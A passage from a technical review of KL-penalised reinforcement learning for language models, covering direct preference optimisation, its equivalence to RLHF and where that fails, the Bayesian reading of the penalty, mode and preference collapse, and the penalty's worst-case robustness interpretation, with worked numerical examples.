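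The rewards are also determined only up to a constant for each prompt, since adding the same amount to every response's reward leaves π* unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat rewards that differ by such a constant as equivalent. They prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, which is the one with Z equal to 1. In the example, subtracting 0.559 from the rewards gives −0.559, 0.441 and 1.441, which are the log-ratios of π*. A reward can therefore be described through its optimal policy without loss of generality, provided that the policy can be any distribution.

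### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues use this to train language models on human preferences without a separate reward model. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring response y_w to response y_l is

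σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The reward model is fitted by maximum likelihood, and then a second stage of training maximises its score minus the KL penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the two stages. It replaces r with the reward that the policy implies, β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. Computing Z would require a sum over every possible response, but Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference. The loss for one comparison is then

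L = −log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ).

The quantity inside σ is the margin. Minimising L fits a reward model that is the policy itself, and by construction the policy is already optimal for the reward it implies. Training needs only a fixed set of comparisons and the log-probabilities of the compared responses under two models. It generates no new text and never measures the KL divergence.

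In the example, people should prefer the third response to the first with probability σ(2) = 0.881. The reference policy has a margin of zero, which gives a predicted probability of 0.5. The trial policy has a margin of 1.723, which gives 0.848. The optimal policy π* has a margin of 2, the only value that gives the true probability.

The gradient shows what training does to the policy:

∇L = −β σ(−margin) [ ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l) ].

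Each step raises the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. Each pair's weight, σ(−margin), is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong preference, so pairs it already ranks correctly with confidence have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

The first test of DPO used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. Across 22 training runs of DPO and other methods, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The two methods have the same ideal solution, so the difference reflects how well each was optimised. In a test on summarising forum posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. The models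 trained had at most 6 billion parameters.

### Where the equivalence fails

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that RLHF and DPO both reach π* given unlimited data and models flexible enough to represent both the true reward and π*. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also requires π* to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. π* may not do so if the reference strongly favours the rejected response.

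The example at β = 1 is such a case. The third response has a reward of 2 and the first has a reward of 0, yet π* produces the first almost twice as often as the third. The log-odds of the third against the first are log(0.05/0.70) = −2.639 under the reference, and the reward difference adds only 2. The third response becomes more likely than the first only when β is below 0.76.

But the derivation of DPO doesn't need the extra condition. It uses only the difference between two rewards, and the formula for that difference holds whichever response π* makes more likely. With unlimited comparisons of the first and third responses, the third would win 88 per cent of them and DPO would settle at a margin of 2. The resulting policy would still favour the first, just as RLHF's would. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can also produce such a policy. Their result is better read as a warning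 that the objective both methods share can preserve a bad reference's mistakes when the penalty is strong. They propose adding a constraint that the policy must make the preferred response more likely than the other, which changes the objective for both methods.

Finite data causes a more definite failure. Suppose the data contain one comparison for each pair of the three responses, and the better response wins each time. The DPO loss then has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the margins grow. Training pushes the policy towards always giving the third response, whatever the value of β, so the penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves from the reference. A separate reward model has the same loss, so its scores also tend to grow without limit, but its designers can limit them before any policy trains on them. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a variant of DPO, called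 IPO, that trains towards a fixed margin instead.

The loss also depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so training can lower it by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues in which even preferred responses often ended up with almost no probability.

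The equivalence can fail even with unlimited data if the model cannot represent every policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a case with three responses whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each response probability 1/3. The trained policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising θ therefore makes the first response more likely and the second, which has the highest reward, less likely.

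Suppose β is 10 and all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first usually wins, so DPO raises θ to 0.1, and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.968. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ to about −0.05 and raise the expected reward to 1.017. If the comparisons had been between the first and second responses, DPO would also have lowered θ to about −0.05. When no available policy implies the true reward, DPO fits the nearest reward that an available policy does imply, and which reward is nearest depends on how often each pair appears in the data. RLHF maximises J over the available policies, which is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π*) over them, by the identity at the start of this section.

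Gopalan and colleagues' correction gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable number, which absorbs the part of the reward that the policy can't express. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 after DPO and 39.3 with the correction. This large difference doesn't establish how much of DPO's deficit came from the policy's inability to express part of the reward.

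Whether RLHF or DPO does better can depend on which model is limited. Shi and colleagues show that if the reward model is weak and the policy is flexible enough, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it doesn't rely on the reward model. If both models are limited, either method can do better. They tested these predictions with a 774-million-parameter model, using an online form of DPO that collects new comparisons during training. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they weakened the reward model instead.

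In practice, the policy is more likely to be the weak part. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while a policy that generates text token by token has to account for the rewards of everything that might follow each token. Shi and colleagues argue that DPO also needs more data for this reason. They constructed a task in which the reward depends on only k out of d features. With n comparisons, the squared error of a separate reward model falls like k log d/n, while DPO's can't fall faster than d/n. With k = 10 and d = 1,000, these rates differ by a factor of about 14. But the faster rate assumes an estimator that in effect searches over which features matter. For the estimator that is practical to compute, they prove only √(k log d/n), which is no better than d/n in the range where their lower bound for DPO applies. The experimental evidence is more direct. With between 1,000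 and 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models ranked responses better than DPO, and the advantage appeared as the data got scarcer.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause of this kind of gap. They trained both types of reward model from the same six language models, with the same data and loss. The rewards implied by a policy were usually less accurate than those from a separate reward model on new responses of the kind seen in training, and on paraphrased or translated responses. They were at least as accurate on mathematics and code, which were absent from the training data. Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to the log-ratio itself. Raising the probability of one response raises the probability of its particular tokens, but may leave unchanged or even lower the probability of another response that means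 the same thing in different words. A separate reward model scores an internal representation of the whole text, and two such responses can have similar representations.

A policy can learn to judge responses without learning to write good ones, so an inability to write them doesn't explain poor judgement. A model trained to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, identified them with 99.3 per cent accuracy but couldn't produce a single correct one. The implied reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference policy. A correct answer can therefore get a high reward by becoming a hundred times more likely, yet still be so rare that the model almost never gives it.

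## The Bayesian reading and the dispute over it

The formula for π* multiplies each action's starting probability by a factor and rescales the results, which is also how Bayes' theorem updates a belief. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as an actual Bayesian update and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models.

They argue that without a penalty, a learner that maximises reward ends up giving only the highest-scoring response, which ruins it as a language model. The KL penalty turns the problem into Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They also point out that methods that move a model towards a target distribution without maximising any reward work about as well, and infer that penalised training succeeds because it matches a distribution. Describing it as reward maximisation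 is then still correct, but gives no reason to put a log-ratio in the reward.

### The reward as evidence

The mathematical part of this argument is exact. π* is the reference policy conditioned on acceptance by a checker that accepts each response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward. (Subtracting r_max keeps the probabilities at or below 1 and doesn't affect π*.) In the three-response example with β at 1, the checker accepts the first response 13.5 per cent of the time, the second 36.8 per cent and the third always. It accepts 23.7 per cent of what the reference policy produces, and the accepted responses occur in the proportions 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211, which are their probabilities under π*.

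Statisticians call the overall acceptance probability, 0.237, the evidence, which is a slightly different use of the word. For a language model, this number, like Z, is a sum over too many texts to compute. Variational inference avoids the sum by taking a policy π that is easy to sample from and computing the average log-probability of acceptance under π, minus KL(π‖π_ref). This quantity is called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds the log of the evidence. The gap between them is exactly KL(π‖π*), so raising the bound moves π towards the posterior. It also raises J, because the bound equals (J − r_max)/β.

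The weak point of this reading is that nobody observes the checker's verdicts, so exp(r/β) is a probability of acceptance only by definition. Sometimes the definition is natural. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then β = 1 gives the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. But β = 0.5 squares that probability, as though each text had to pass two independent checks, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine how many checks there should be. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues concede that β has no clear meaning here, and that the target is a by-product of the reward and β rather than something the designer chose.

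The trained model also differs from the optimum. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, writes that RLHF conditions the model on preferences "in the limit". He distinguishes this from Hubinger and colleagues' stronger hypothesis that models trained with RLHF in practice are best understood as conditioned versions of the original model. The identity for J supports only the claim about the limit.

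### Is collapse always bad?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that collapse is a separate problem from poor exploration or a faulty reward. They say we wouldn't want a model that gives only the best response, even if the learner explored perfectly and the reward captured human preferences exactly. They cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. However, the rewards in such experiments were imperfect, so the models may have collapsed onto bad outputs, which is a different failure from collapsing onto the best one.

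One view is that staying close to the reference policy is a stopgap until the reward improves. If one response really is the best, always giving it looks like success. Someone who wants the shortest path through a maze has no use for the second shortest. Where variety does matter, the designer can reward it, for example by scoring ten drafts as a set or by rewarding an attempt for succeeding where earlier attempts failed. There is no particular reason to expect web text to contain the right amount of variety for either purpose.

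Korbak, Perez and Buckley anticipate part of this objection. They argue that keeping a full distribution over answers is useful even when the user wants one answer, because it shows how uncertain the model is. They add that a model's single most likely output is often poor, and that methods which compare several samples do better. That is true, but the most likely output isn't the one with the highest reward, so this is a weak argument against a learner with a perfect reward.

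Korbak's better defence is that designers can never be sure they have the right reward. Human text carries a lot of information about what people want, and he argues that staying near it keeps an agent's behaviour understandable. This is a reason to have a prior, but it gives up the assumption of a perfect reward, on which the case against collapse was supposed to rest. Whether collapse is a problem may also depend on what the model is for. A text predictor should keep a distribution, while an agent that uses tools needs a good action in each situation.

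Another reply is that the policy should stay near its starting point, but the KL penalty may not be essential. When training moves the policy only a little, any method that raises reward while controlling the size of the change can probably work. PPO already limits each update, so with careful tuning it may not need the penalty. Defenders of the Bayesian reading answer that early stopping and limited updates are implicit KL penalties.

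An idealised calculation partly supports both sides. Suppose each update is the exact optimum for a penalty of strength η towards the previous policy. Then k updates multiply the reference probabilities by exp(r/η) k times, and the result is π* for β = η/k. Ten updates with η = 10 reach the same policy as a fixed penalty with β = 1. For a given η, the number of updates therefore sets the effective β, but a learner that never stops will still collapse.

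### Matching a distribution without a reward

The main example of matching a target distribution without maximising a reward is generative distributional control (GDC). The designer specifies an unnormalised target, P. To stop a model from swearing, for instance, the designer can set P to the reference probability for texts without curse words and to zero for all others, which keeps the clean texts in their original proportions. Training then minimises the forward KL divergence from the normalised target to the policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley report results comparable with those of penalised reinforcement learning.

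GDC can also impose requirements on the whole distribution, such as that half of all generated texts mention women. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues say that a reward for single texts can't define such a goal. Such a reward can't specify the 50 per cent directly, but a learner with a KL penalty can still reach it. If the reference policy mentions women in 10 per cent of texts, a reward of β log 9 for each text that mentions women raises the share in π* to exactly half.

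Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that reward maximisation fails without divergence minimisation, while divergence minimisation works without reward maximisation, and they call this a double dissociation. But plain reward maximisation is the limit of the penalised problem as β goes to zero, so it can also be described as matching a degenerate distribution. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of target matters, but not that the reward description is unnecessary.

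That description has helped improve GDC. Its updates use P/π in place of a reward and have the same high variance as ordinary policy gradients. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues therefore added a baseline, as is done in reinforcement learning. The average of P/π is the same for every policy, so they could estimate the baseline from samples gathered throughout training. With the baseline, models met their constraints better, needed fewer samples and trained more stably on small batches.

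### Choosing a target, then a method

The Bayesian reading is useful mainly because it separates the choice of target distribution from the method of reaching it. A bad result can then mean either that the designer chose the wrong distribution or that training failed to approximate the right one.

The Bayesian reading also suggests ways to sample from π* without training the model. The imaginary checker is doing rejection sampling, which draws responses from the reference and keeps some of them. In the example, it needs an average of 4.2 drafts for each response it keeps. This number is the coverage coefficient, which Foster and colleagues use to measure the difficulty of learning. When good responses are rare, rejection sampling needs too many drafts to be practical.

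Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, apply a more efficient method to agents built on models whose weights they can't change. They run several attempts at a task in parallel, and a small separate model estimates how much more reward each attempt will earn. At chosen steps, the algorithm tends to drop weak attempts and duplicate strong ones. If the estimates are exact, the distribution of the weighted attempts approaches π* as the number of attempts grows.

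The method beat prompting on benchmarks for online shopping, science experiments and Minecraft-style crafting. With enough computation, it also beat GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt. But Hwang and colleagues may keep only the attempt with the highest reward, which is no longer a sample from π*, so some of the gain may come from picking the best of many attempts.

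Korbak, Perez and Buckley admit that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β and doesn't yet explain Bai and colleagues' 2022 finding that expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training. The formula for π* partly explains this. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then π* gains σ²/β in expected reward at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is exactly σ√(2 KL). However, this describes the optimal policies for different values of β, and a training run need not pass through them.

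### When the target itself is narrow

Korbak, Perez and Buckley credit the penalty with preserving the original model's diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, on the grounds that π* gives every action some probability if the reference does. The premise is correct, but a policy can give every action some probability and still be very narrow. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, π* produces the third response 99.98 per cent of the time.

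GX-Chen and colleagues make this point general by comparing two responses under π*:

log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β.

If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a common setting, the better one becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, a factor of more than 10⁴³. If their rewards are equal, as with two correct answers to a mathematics problem, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference policy, so weakening the penalty doesn't make the rarer answer more likely relative to the other.

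When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely. In one simulation, a common response had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1, with log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference. The formula predicts that the rarer response becomes more likely once β falls below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10. At β = 0.01, the rarer response is about ten billion times as likely as the common one.

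A forward KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. Its optimum is proportional to π_ref/(Λ − r), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, so equally good responses again keep their reference ratio. (GDC is different, because it minimises forward KL to a chosen target instead of adding a forward KL penalty to a reward.)

Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of all responses above a quality threshold. It picks the good response z that the reference finds most likely, and gives every other good response y the reward

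r(z) + β( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ).

The reference probabilities then cancel, and π* gives every good response the same probability.

To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already produced more often. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

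This experiment doesn't fit well with GX-Chen and colleagues' description of collapse as the natural result of correctly matching the target. The two numbers earn the same reward, so π* keeps the starting model's ratio between them. A run that produces only 2s has therefore missed the target. A run that produces only 1s has also missed it, unless the starting model almost never produced a 2.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a better-fitting explanation, attributing collapse among comparably good outcomes to the expected-return objective itself, which the KL term only opposes. A simple version of the mechanism appears when each response has its own adjustable score. The policy gradient for each score is proportional to that response's probability, so the more probable of two equally good responses gets the larger update.

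The paper's remedy is to divide each reward by the policy's probability of the outcome. Like GDC's P/π, this quotient has the same average for every policy that can produce all the outcomes, so the learner must treat the quotient as a constant when taking the gradient. The update is then the same as GDC's, with the reward as the unnormalised target.

Narrow output thus has two possible causes, which we can distinguish by comparing the trained model's log-ratio between two responses with the ratio formula. If they agree, the target itself is narrow and better optimisation won't help. If they differ, training has missed the target.

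Outside the toy task, the effects were smaller. On creative chat prompts, the count of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training, 3.96 and 3.88 after two standard methods, and 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the 4.62 stands out. In a drug-design task, MARA found 6,834 unique high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the usual method, but they were no more varied in overall structure.

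### Preference collapse

Diversity also matters when people disagree. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a question on which 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other. A policy that maximises reward always gives the majority's answer. They want the policy to reproduce the split, at least where no single answer is correct, by giving each response a probability proportional to eʳ.

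The KL penalty doesn't achieve this even with a perfect reward model. At β = 1, the optimal policy's odds between two answers are the reward model's odds multiplied by the reference policy's. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer tea to coffee, but the reference policy suggests tea only 10 per cent of the time. The optimal policy then suggests tea 0.06/(0.06 + 0.36), or about 14 per cent, of the time. As the reference policy's probability of suggesting tea approaches zero, so does the optimal policy's, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. In Bayesian terms, a prior is supposed to have this effect, but they call it algorithmic bias because nobody has aligned the reference model with anyone's preferences.

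Replacing KL with another divergence of the same general family (the f-divergences) leaves the reference policy's factor in place. To find what would work, Xiao and colleagues look for a term R(π) that makes eʳ, suitably rescaled, the optimum of the average of r + R(π). Setting the derivative to zero gives R + πR′ = −log π + constant, whose solution is

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The last two terms have a constant average, so they don't affect the optimum. This leaves an entropy bonus with a coefficient of exactly 1.

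In practice, the pure entropy bonus degraded the generated text, as it did in Çağatan and Akgün's experiments. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, reached 2,344 for a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Meaningless texts vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and the reward model may score the meaningless ones unreliably. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy bonus only for responses to which the reference policy assigns a reasonably high probability, and keep the log-ratio penalty for the rest. MARA also in effect replaces the penalty with an entropy bonus for selected responses, but it selects them by reward.

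Xiao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's over pairs of sampled responses. The new method reduced it from 2.23 to 1.57 nats for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 nats for the OPT model. The reference models' preferences in such pairs were usually close to 0 or 100 per cent, which they take as evidence that preference collapse occurs in practice.

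These comparisons are between particular texts, but the same opinion can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model recommends coffee in one sentence half the time, and tea in a thousand different sentences that are each 0.05 per cent likely. It recommends the two drinks equally often, yet the coffee sentence is 1,000 times as likely as any one tea sentence. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length cause many of the extreme ratios, since a text's probability tends to fall exponentially as it gets longer. Their measure may therefore overstate how far minority opinions disappear.

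## The penalty as a worst case over possible rewards

The Bayesian reading takes the reward as given. A designer who suspects that the reward contains errors may instead want to know how low a policy's expected reward could be in the worst case. For one particular set of possible errors, this worst-case value is exactly the penalised objective, J(π).

### An adversary with a budget

Imagine an adversary who sees the policy π and then subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward for each action. Some of these amounts can be negative, which raises the reward. The adversary tries to make the policy's expected reward as low as possible, subject to one constraint:

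Σₐ π_ref(a) exp( Δ(a)/β ) ≤ 1.

How much can the adversary take away? For any reward r, no policy scores more than β log Z on the penalised objective. Putting Δ in place of r gives the variational formula for KL divergence:

E_π[Δ] − β KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ β log Σₐ π_ref(a) exp( Δ(a)/β ).

The constraint makes the right-hand side zero or negative, so E_π[Δ] is at most β KL(π‖π_ref). The adversary reaches this limit by choosing

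Δ(a) = β log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ),

which is allowed because the sum in the constraint becomes Σ π(a) = 1. Therefore

min E_π[r − Δ] = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = J(π),

where the minimum is over all allowed Δ. The reward that the adversary leaves behind, r − Δ, is the penalised reward.

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, give a version of this argument for a single decision. Their adversary has no fixed limit and instead incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with Δ. The adversary's best perturbation is again β times the log-ratio, up to a constant that is the same for every action.

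The coin game, with the fair coin as the reference and β at 1, shows the adversary's choices.

| Policy | Δ for heads | Δ for tails | Heads reward left | Tails reward left | Worst expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Heads 73.1% | 0.380 | −0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Heads 90% | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.412 | 1.609 | 0.532 |

In the last row, the constraint holds exactly, since 0.5 × e^0.588 + 0.5 × e^−1.609 = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The perturbation lowers the expected reward by 0.368, which is the KL divergence. Other allowed choices lower it by less. If the adversary takes 0.3 from heads, it must add at least 0.431 to tails, so the net loss is at most 0.227. If it takes 0.65, it must add at least 2.471, so the net loss is at most 0.338.

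The constraint depends only on π_ref and β, so the set of allowed rewards is the same for every policy. J(π) is the lowest expected reward over this set, and the policy determines which member gives that lowest value. A frozen penalised reward is one member of the set, which also explains why its expected value is never below J.

### One fixed reward at the equilibrium

The second row of the table shows π*, under which every action has the same penalised reward, β log Z, here 0.620. Ortega and Lee identify this equality as the indifference typical of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

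If the adversary moves first, the learner picks the action with the highest remaining reward, so the adversary does best by reducing every action's reward to the same value c. The constraint becomes Σ π_ref exp((r − c)/β) ≤ 1, and the smallest c that satisfies it is β log Z. The order of play therefore doesn't matter, and at the equilibrium the adversary's reward function doesn't change in response to the learner.

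The worst-case view gives a formal answer to the complaint that the penalised reward isn't a reward. In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) consider any objective that is concave, and continuous in a weak sense, in how often the policy visits each state and action. They prove that the best policy under such an objective is also optimal for an ordinary, fixed reward, which is the one the adversary picks.

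This result is weaker than it sounds, though, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal, not only π*. The same happens over several steps. Husain and colleagues show that, under a further technical condition, which a KL penalty towards a uniform policy meets, the adversary's reward has the form V(s) − γE[V(s′)] for some function V of the state. This is a potential-based shaping term with no other reward added, so every policy has the same expected return.

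### Which errors the set allows

The adversary can always leave the reward unchanged, since Δ = 0 makes the sum 1. Because the exponential function is convex, the constraint forces the average of Δ under π_ref to be zero or negative, so the adversary can never lower the reference policy's expected reward. Under this constraint, a proxy reward that overestimates one action must underestimate others.

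The set allows large overestimates only for actions the reference rarely takes. The adversary can lower the reward of an action with reference probability p by at most β log(1/p), which is 0.69β for an action taken half the time, 6.9β for one taken once in a thousand times and 13.8β for one taken once in a million. When the action is rare, the other rewards also need to rise much less to compensate. If the adversary subtracts 5β from the reward of a one-in-a-thousand action, adding 0.16β to the reward of every other action is enough.

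Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, plot the allowed rewards for two actions that earn 1.1 and 0.8. The formulas give these values for a uniform reference:

| β | π* for the first action | Largest possible cut to the first reward | Worst-case Δ | Both rewards become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.507 | 6.93 | (0.149, −0.151) | 0.951 |
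| 1 | 0.574 | 0.693 | (0.139, −0.161) | 0.961 |
| 0.1 | 0.953 | 0.069 | (0.064, −0.236) | 1.036 |

With a strong penalty, the boundary of the set is almost a straight line near the original rewards. The adversary can lower one reward if it raises the other enough to keep the average reward under the reference policy about the same. As the penalty weakens, the boundary bends into a right angle with its corner near the original rewards, and neither reward can fall by much. The slope of the boundary at the worst-case point gives the ratio of the two actions' probabilities under π*.

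Brekelmans and colleagues also trained an agent in a small grid world, where it earned 5 for collecting a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the goal, the worst-case perturbation lowers the reward for moving towards the goal and raises it for moving towards the water.

### The guarantee

Suppose the true reward is r′ = r − Δ for some allowed Δ. Then E_π[r′] ≥ J(π), so a policy's expected true reward is at least its penalised score on the proxy. This lower bound holds for every policy, even if training did not reach the optimum, and it is highest for π*.

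The variational formula also gives a bound for errors outside the set. For any true reward r′,

E_π[r′] ≥ J(π) − β log Σₐ π_ref(a) exp( (r(a) − r′(a))/β ).

If the proxy overestimates every action by 0.1, the last term is also 0.1, so the penalty offsets none of the error. If the proxy overestimates a one-in-a-thousand response by 20β and is right about everything else, the last term is 13.1β, so the penalty offsets only 6.9β of the error. With heavy-tailed errors the sum can be infinite, and then there is no guarantee.

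Even when the true reward is inside the set, π* can earn less than the reference policy. In the coin game, an allowed perturbation makes the true rewards 0.4 for heads and 1.727 for tails. π* then earns 0.757, which is above its guaranteed 0.620, but the reference policy, a fair coin, would have earned 1.063.

We also have no general reason to expect the true reward to be in the set. The designer fixes the set by choosing π_ref and β, while a reward model's errors depend on how it was trained. A designer could test the constraint by obtaining true scores for samples from the reference policy, but rare, large overestimates can dominate the sum, and a modest sample would probably miss them.

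### Other penalties and other sets

Brekelmans and colleagues extend the analysis to α-divergences, a family that includes KL(π‖π_ref) at α = 1, the forward KL divergence as α → 0, and half the chi-squared divergence at α = 2. For each divergence, the worst-case perturbation is the gradient of the penalty with respect to the action probabilities.

This corrects the halved gradient that a learner gets when it freezes a chi-squared penalty. If the penalty is β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the adversary's perturbation is β(π/π_ref − 1) minus β/2 times the divergence. The perturbation's average under π equals the penalty, and freezing the perturbation gives the full gradient. Other smooth, convex penalties also have a form that a learner can safely freeze, but it may include a quantity computed from all the actions.

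The indifference property is less general. With α = 2, β = 0.1 and the same two rewards, the optimal policy always takes the first action. The worst-case perturbations are 0.05 and −0.15, which leave rewards of 1.05 and 0.95. π* is the only optimal policy under these fixed rewards. At the same β, the set is wider than the KL set for α = −1 and narrower for α = 3.

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves a similar result for an entropy bonus, assuming a finite reward and a policy that gives every action some probability. It sets β to 1 and requires log Σ exp(Δ) to be at most a constant ε, with no reference policy in the sum. When there are several steps, it averages this quantity over the states the policy visits, so the set of possible rewards depends on the policy.

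For a single decision, the worst case is E_π[r] + H(π) − ε, which is the entropy objective shifted by a constant, but the constant affects what the result means. If ε is 0, the original reward is outside the set, and the adversary does best by subtracting log π from the reward. Since log π is never positive, this never lowers the reward. For the coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the adversary would raise the reward for heads to 1.105 and for tails to 2.303. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the policy is then robust only to increases in the reward. They also show that this version of the set leads to the odd conclusion that a stronger entropy bonus makes a policy less robust.

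They solve this by using the KL divergence from a uniform policy, which is equivalent to setting ε to the logarithm of the number of actions. The optimal policy stays the same, but the set of possible rewards now contains the original reward, and the guarantee for the 90 per cent coin falls from 1.225 to 0.532.

Eysenbach and Levine also tested policies on four simulated control tasks, using the worst-case reward r − log π. Only policies trained with an entropy bonus did well. However, the average of that reward is the entropy objective those policies were trained on, so the test mainly confirms that the training worked. It provides little evidence about reward errors from other sources.

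*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a converse result. For any collection of possible rewards, there is a single reward for which entropy-regularised training finds a policy with the best worst case over that collection. The proof uses the logarithm of such a policy as the reward, so a designer would have to solve the worst-case problem before constructing this reward.

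### Starting from the errors

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) works in the other direction, from a set of possible reward errors to a penalty. If the environment's dynamics are known and the possible errors in one state don't depend on those in another, the right penalty at each state is the most that any error in the set could reduce the policy's expected reward there.

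Suppose the vector of errors at a state has length at most δ. The penalty is δ times the length of the vector of action probabilities, which is 0.906δ for the 90 per cent coin and 0.707δ for the fair one. This penalty accounts for a small overestimate of every action at once, which the KL set excludes. But it is always smallest when probability is spread evenly over the actions, so it can't keep a language model close to sensible text.

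To recover the KL penalty, Derman and colleagues need a set of possible rewards that changes with the policy. Each action's reward can fall by at most β times its log-ratio, regardless of how the other rewards change. For the 90 per cent coin at β = 1, the reward for heads can fall by at most 0.588 and the reward for tails must rise by at least 1.609. The worst case is the same as before, but this set is smaller than the one Brekelmans and colleagues found and excludes the original reward.

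A penalty on the policy alone covers errors in the reward. To also cover errors in the environment's dynamics, Derman and colleagues add a second penalty that depends on the value function. In a five-by-five grid world, evaluating a policy with both penalties took 0.02 seconds, compared with 54.8 seconds for solving the worst-case problem directly.

Eysenbach and Levine prove that entropy-regularised training maximises a lower bound on the worst case over changed dynamics. The proof requires positive rewards and training on a more pessimistic reward, built from the logarithm of the original and the randomness of the environment. In practice, entropy regularisation also helped with the ordinary reward. When they moved the hole in a simulated peg-insertion task by 1.5 or 2 centimetres in the most harmful direction, only the policy trained with an entropy bonus kept succeeding. With larger shifts,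 neither policy could do the task.

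## Penalties over a sequence of actions

A designer can penalise a language model's response with one log-ratio for the whole text or one for each token, and the expected total is the same. This also holds for an agent acting in an environment, as long as the environment is the same for the reference policy.

### From trajectories to steps

Under π, a trajectory has the probability

P_π = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × …

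The reference policy's trajectories have the same environment factors, p, so these cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities. The logarithm of that ratio is the sum of log(π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) over the steps. Averaging over the learner's trajectories gives the chain rule:

KL(P_π‖P_ref) = E_π[ Σ_t KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t) ) ].

The states on the right are those the learner reaches, so a departure from the reference policy in a state it almost never enters adds little to the total divergence. But a divergence of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a thousand tokens.

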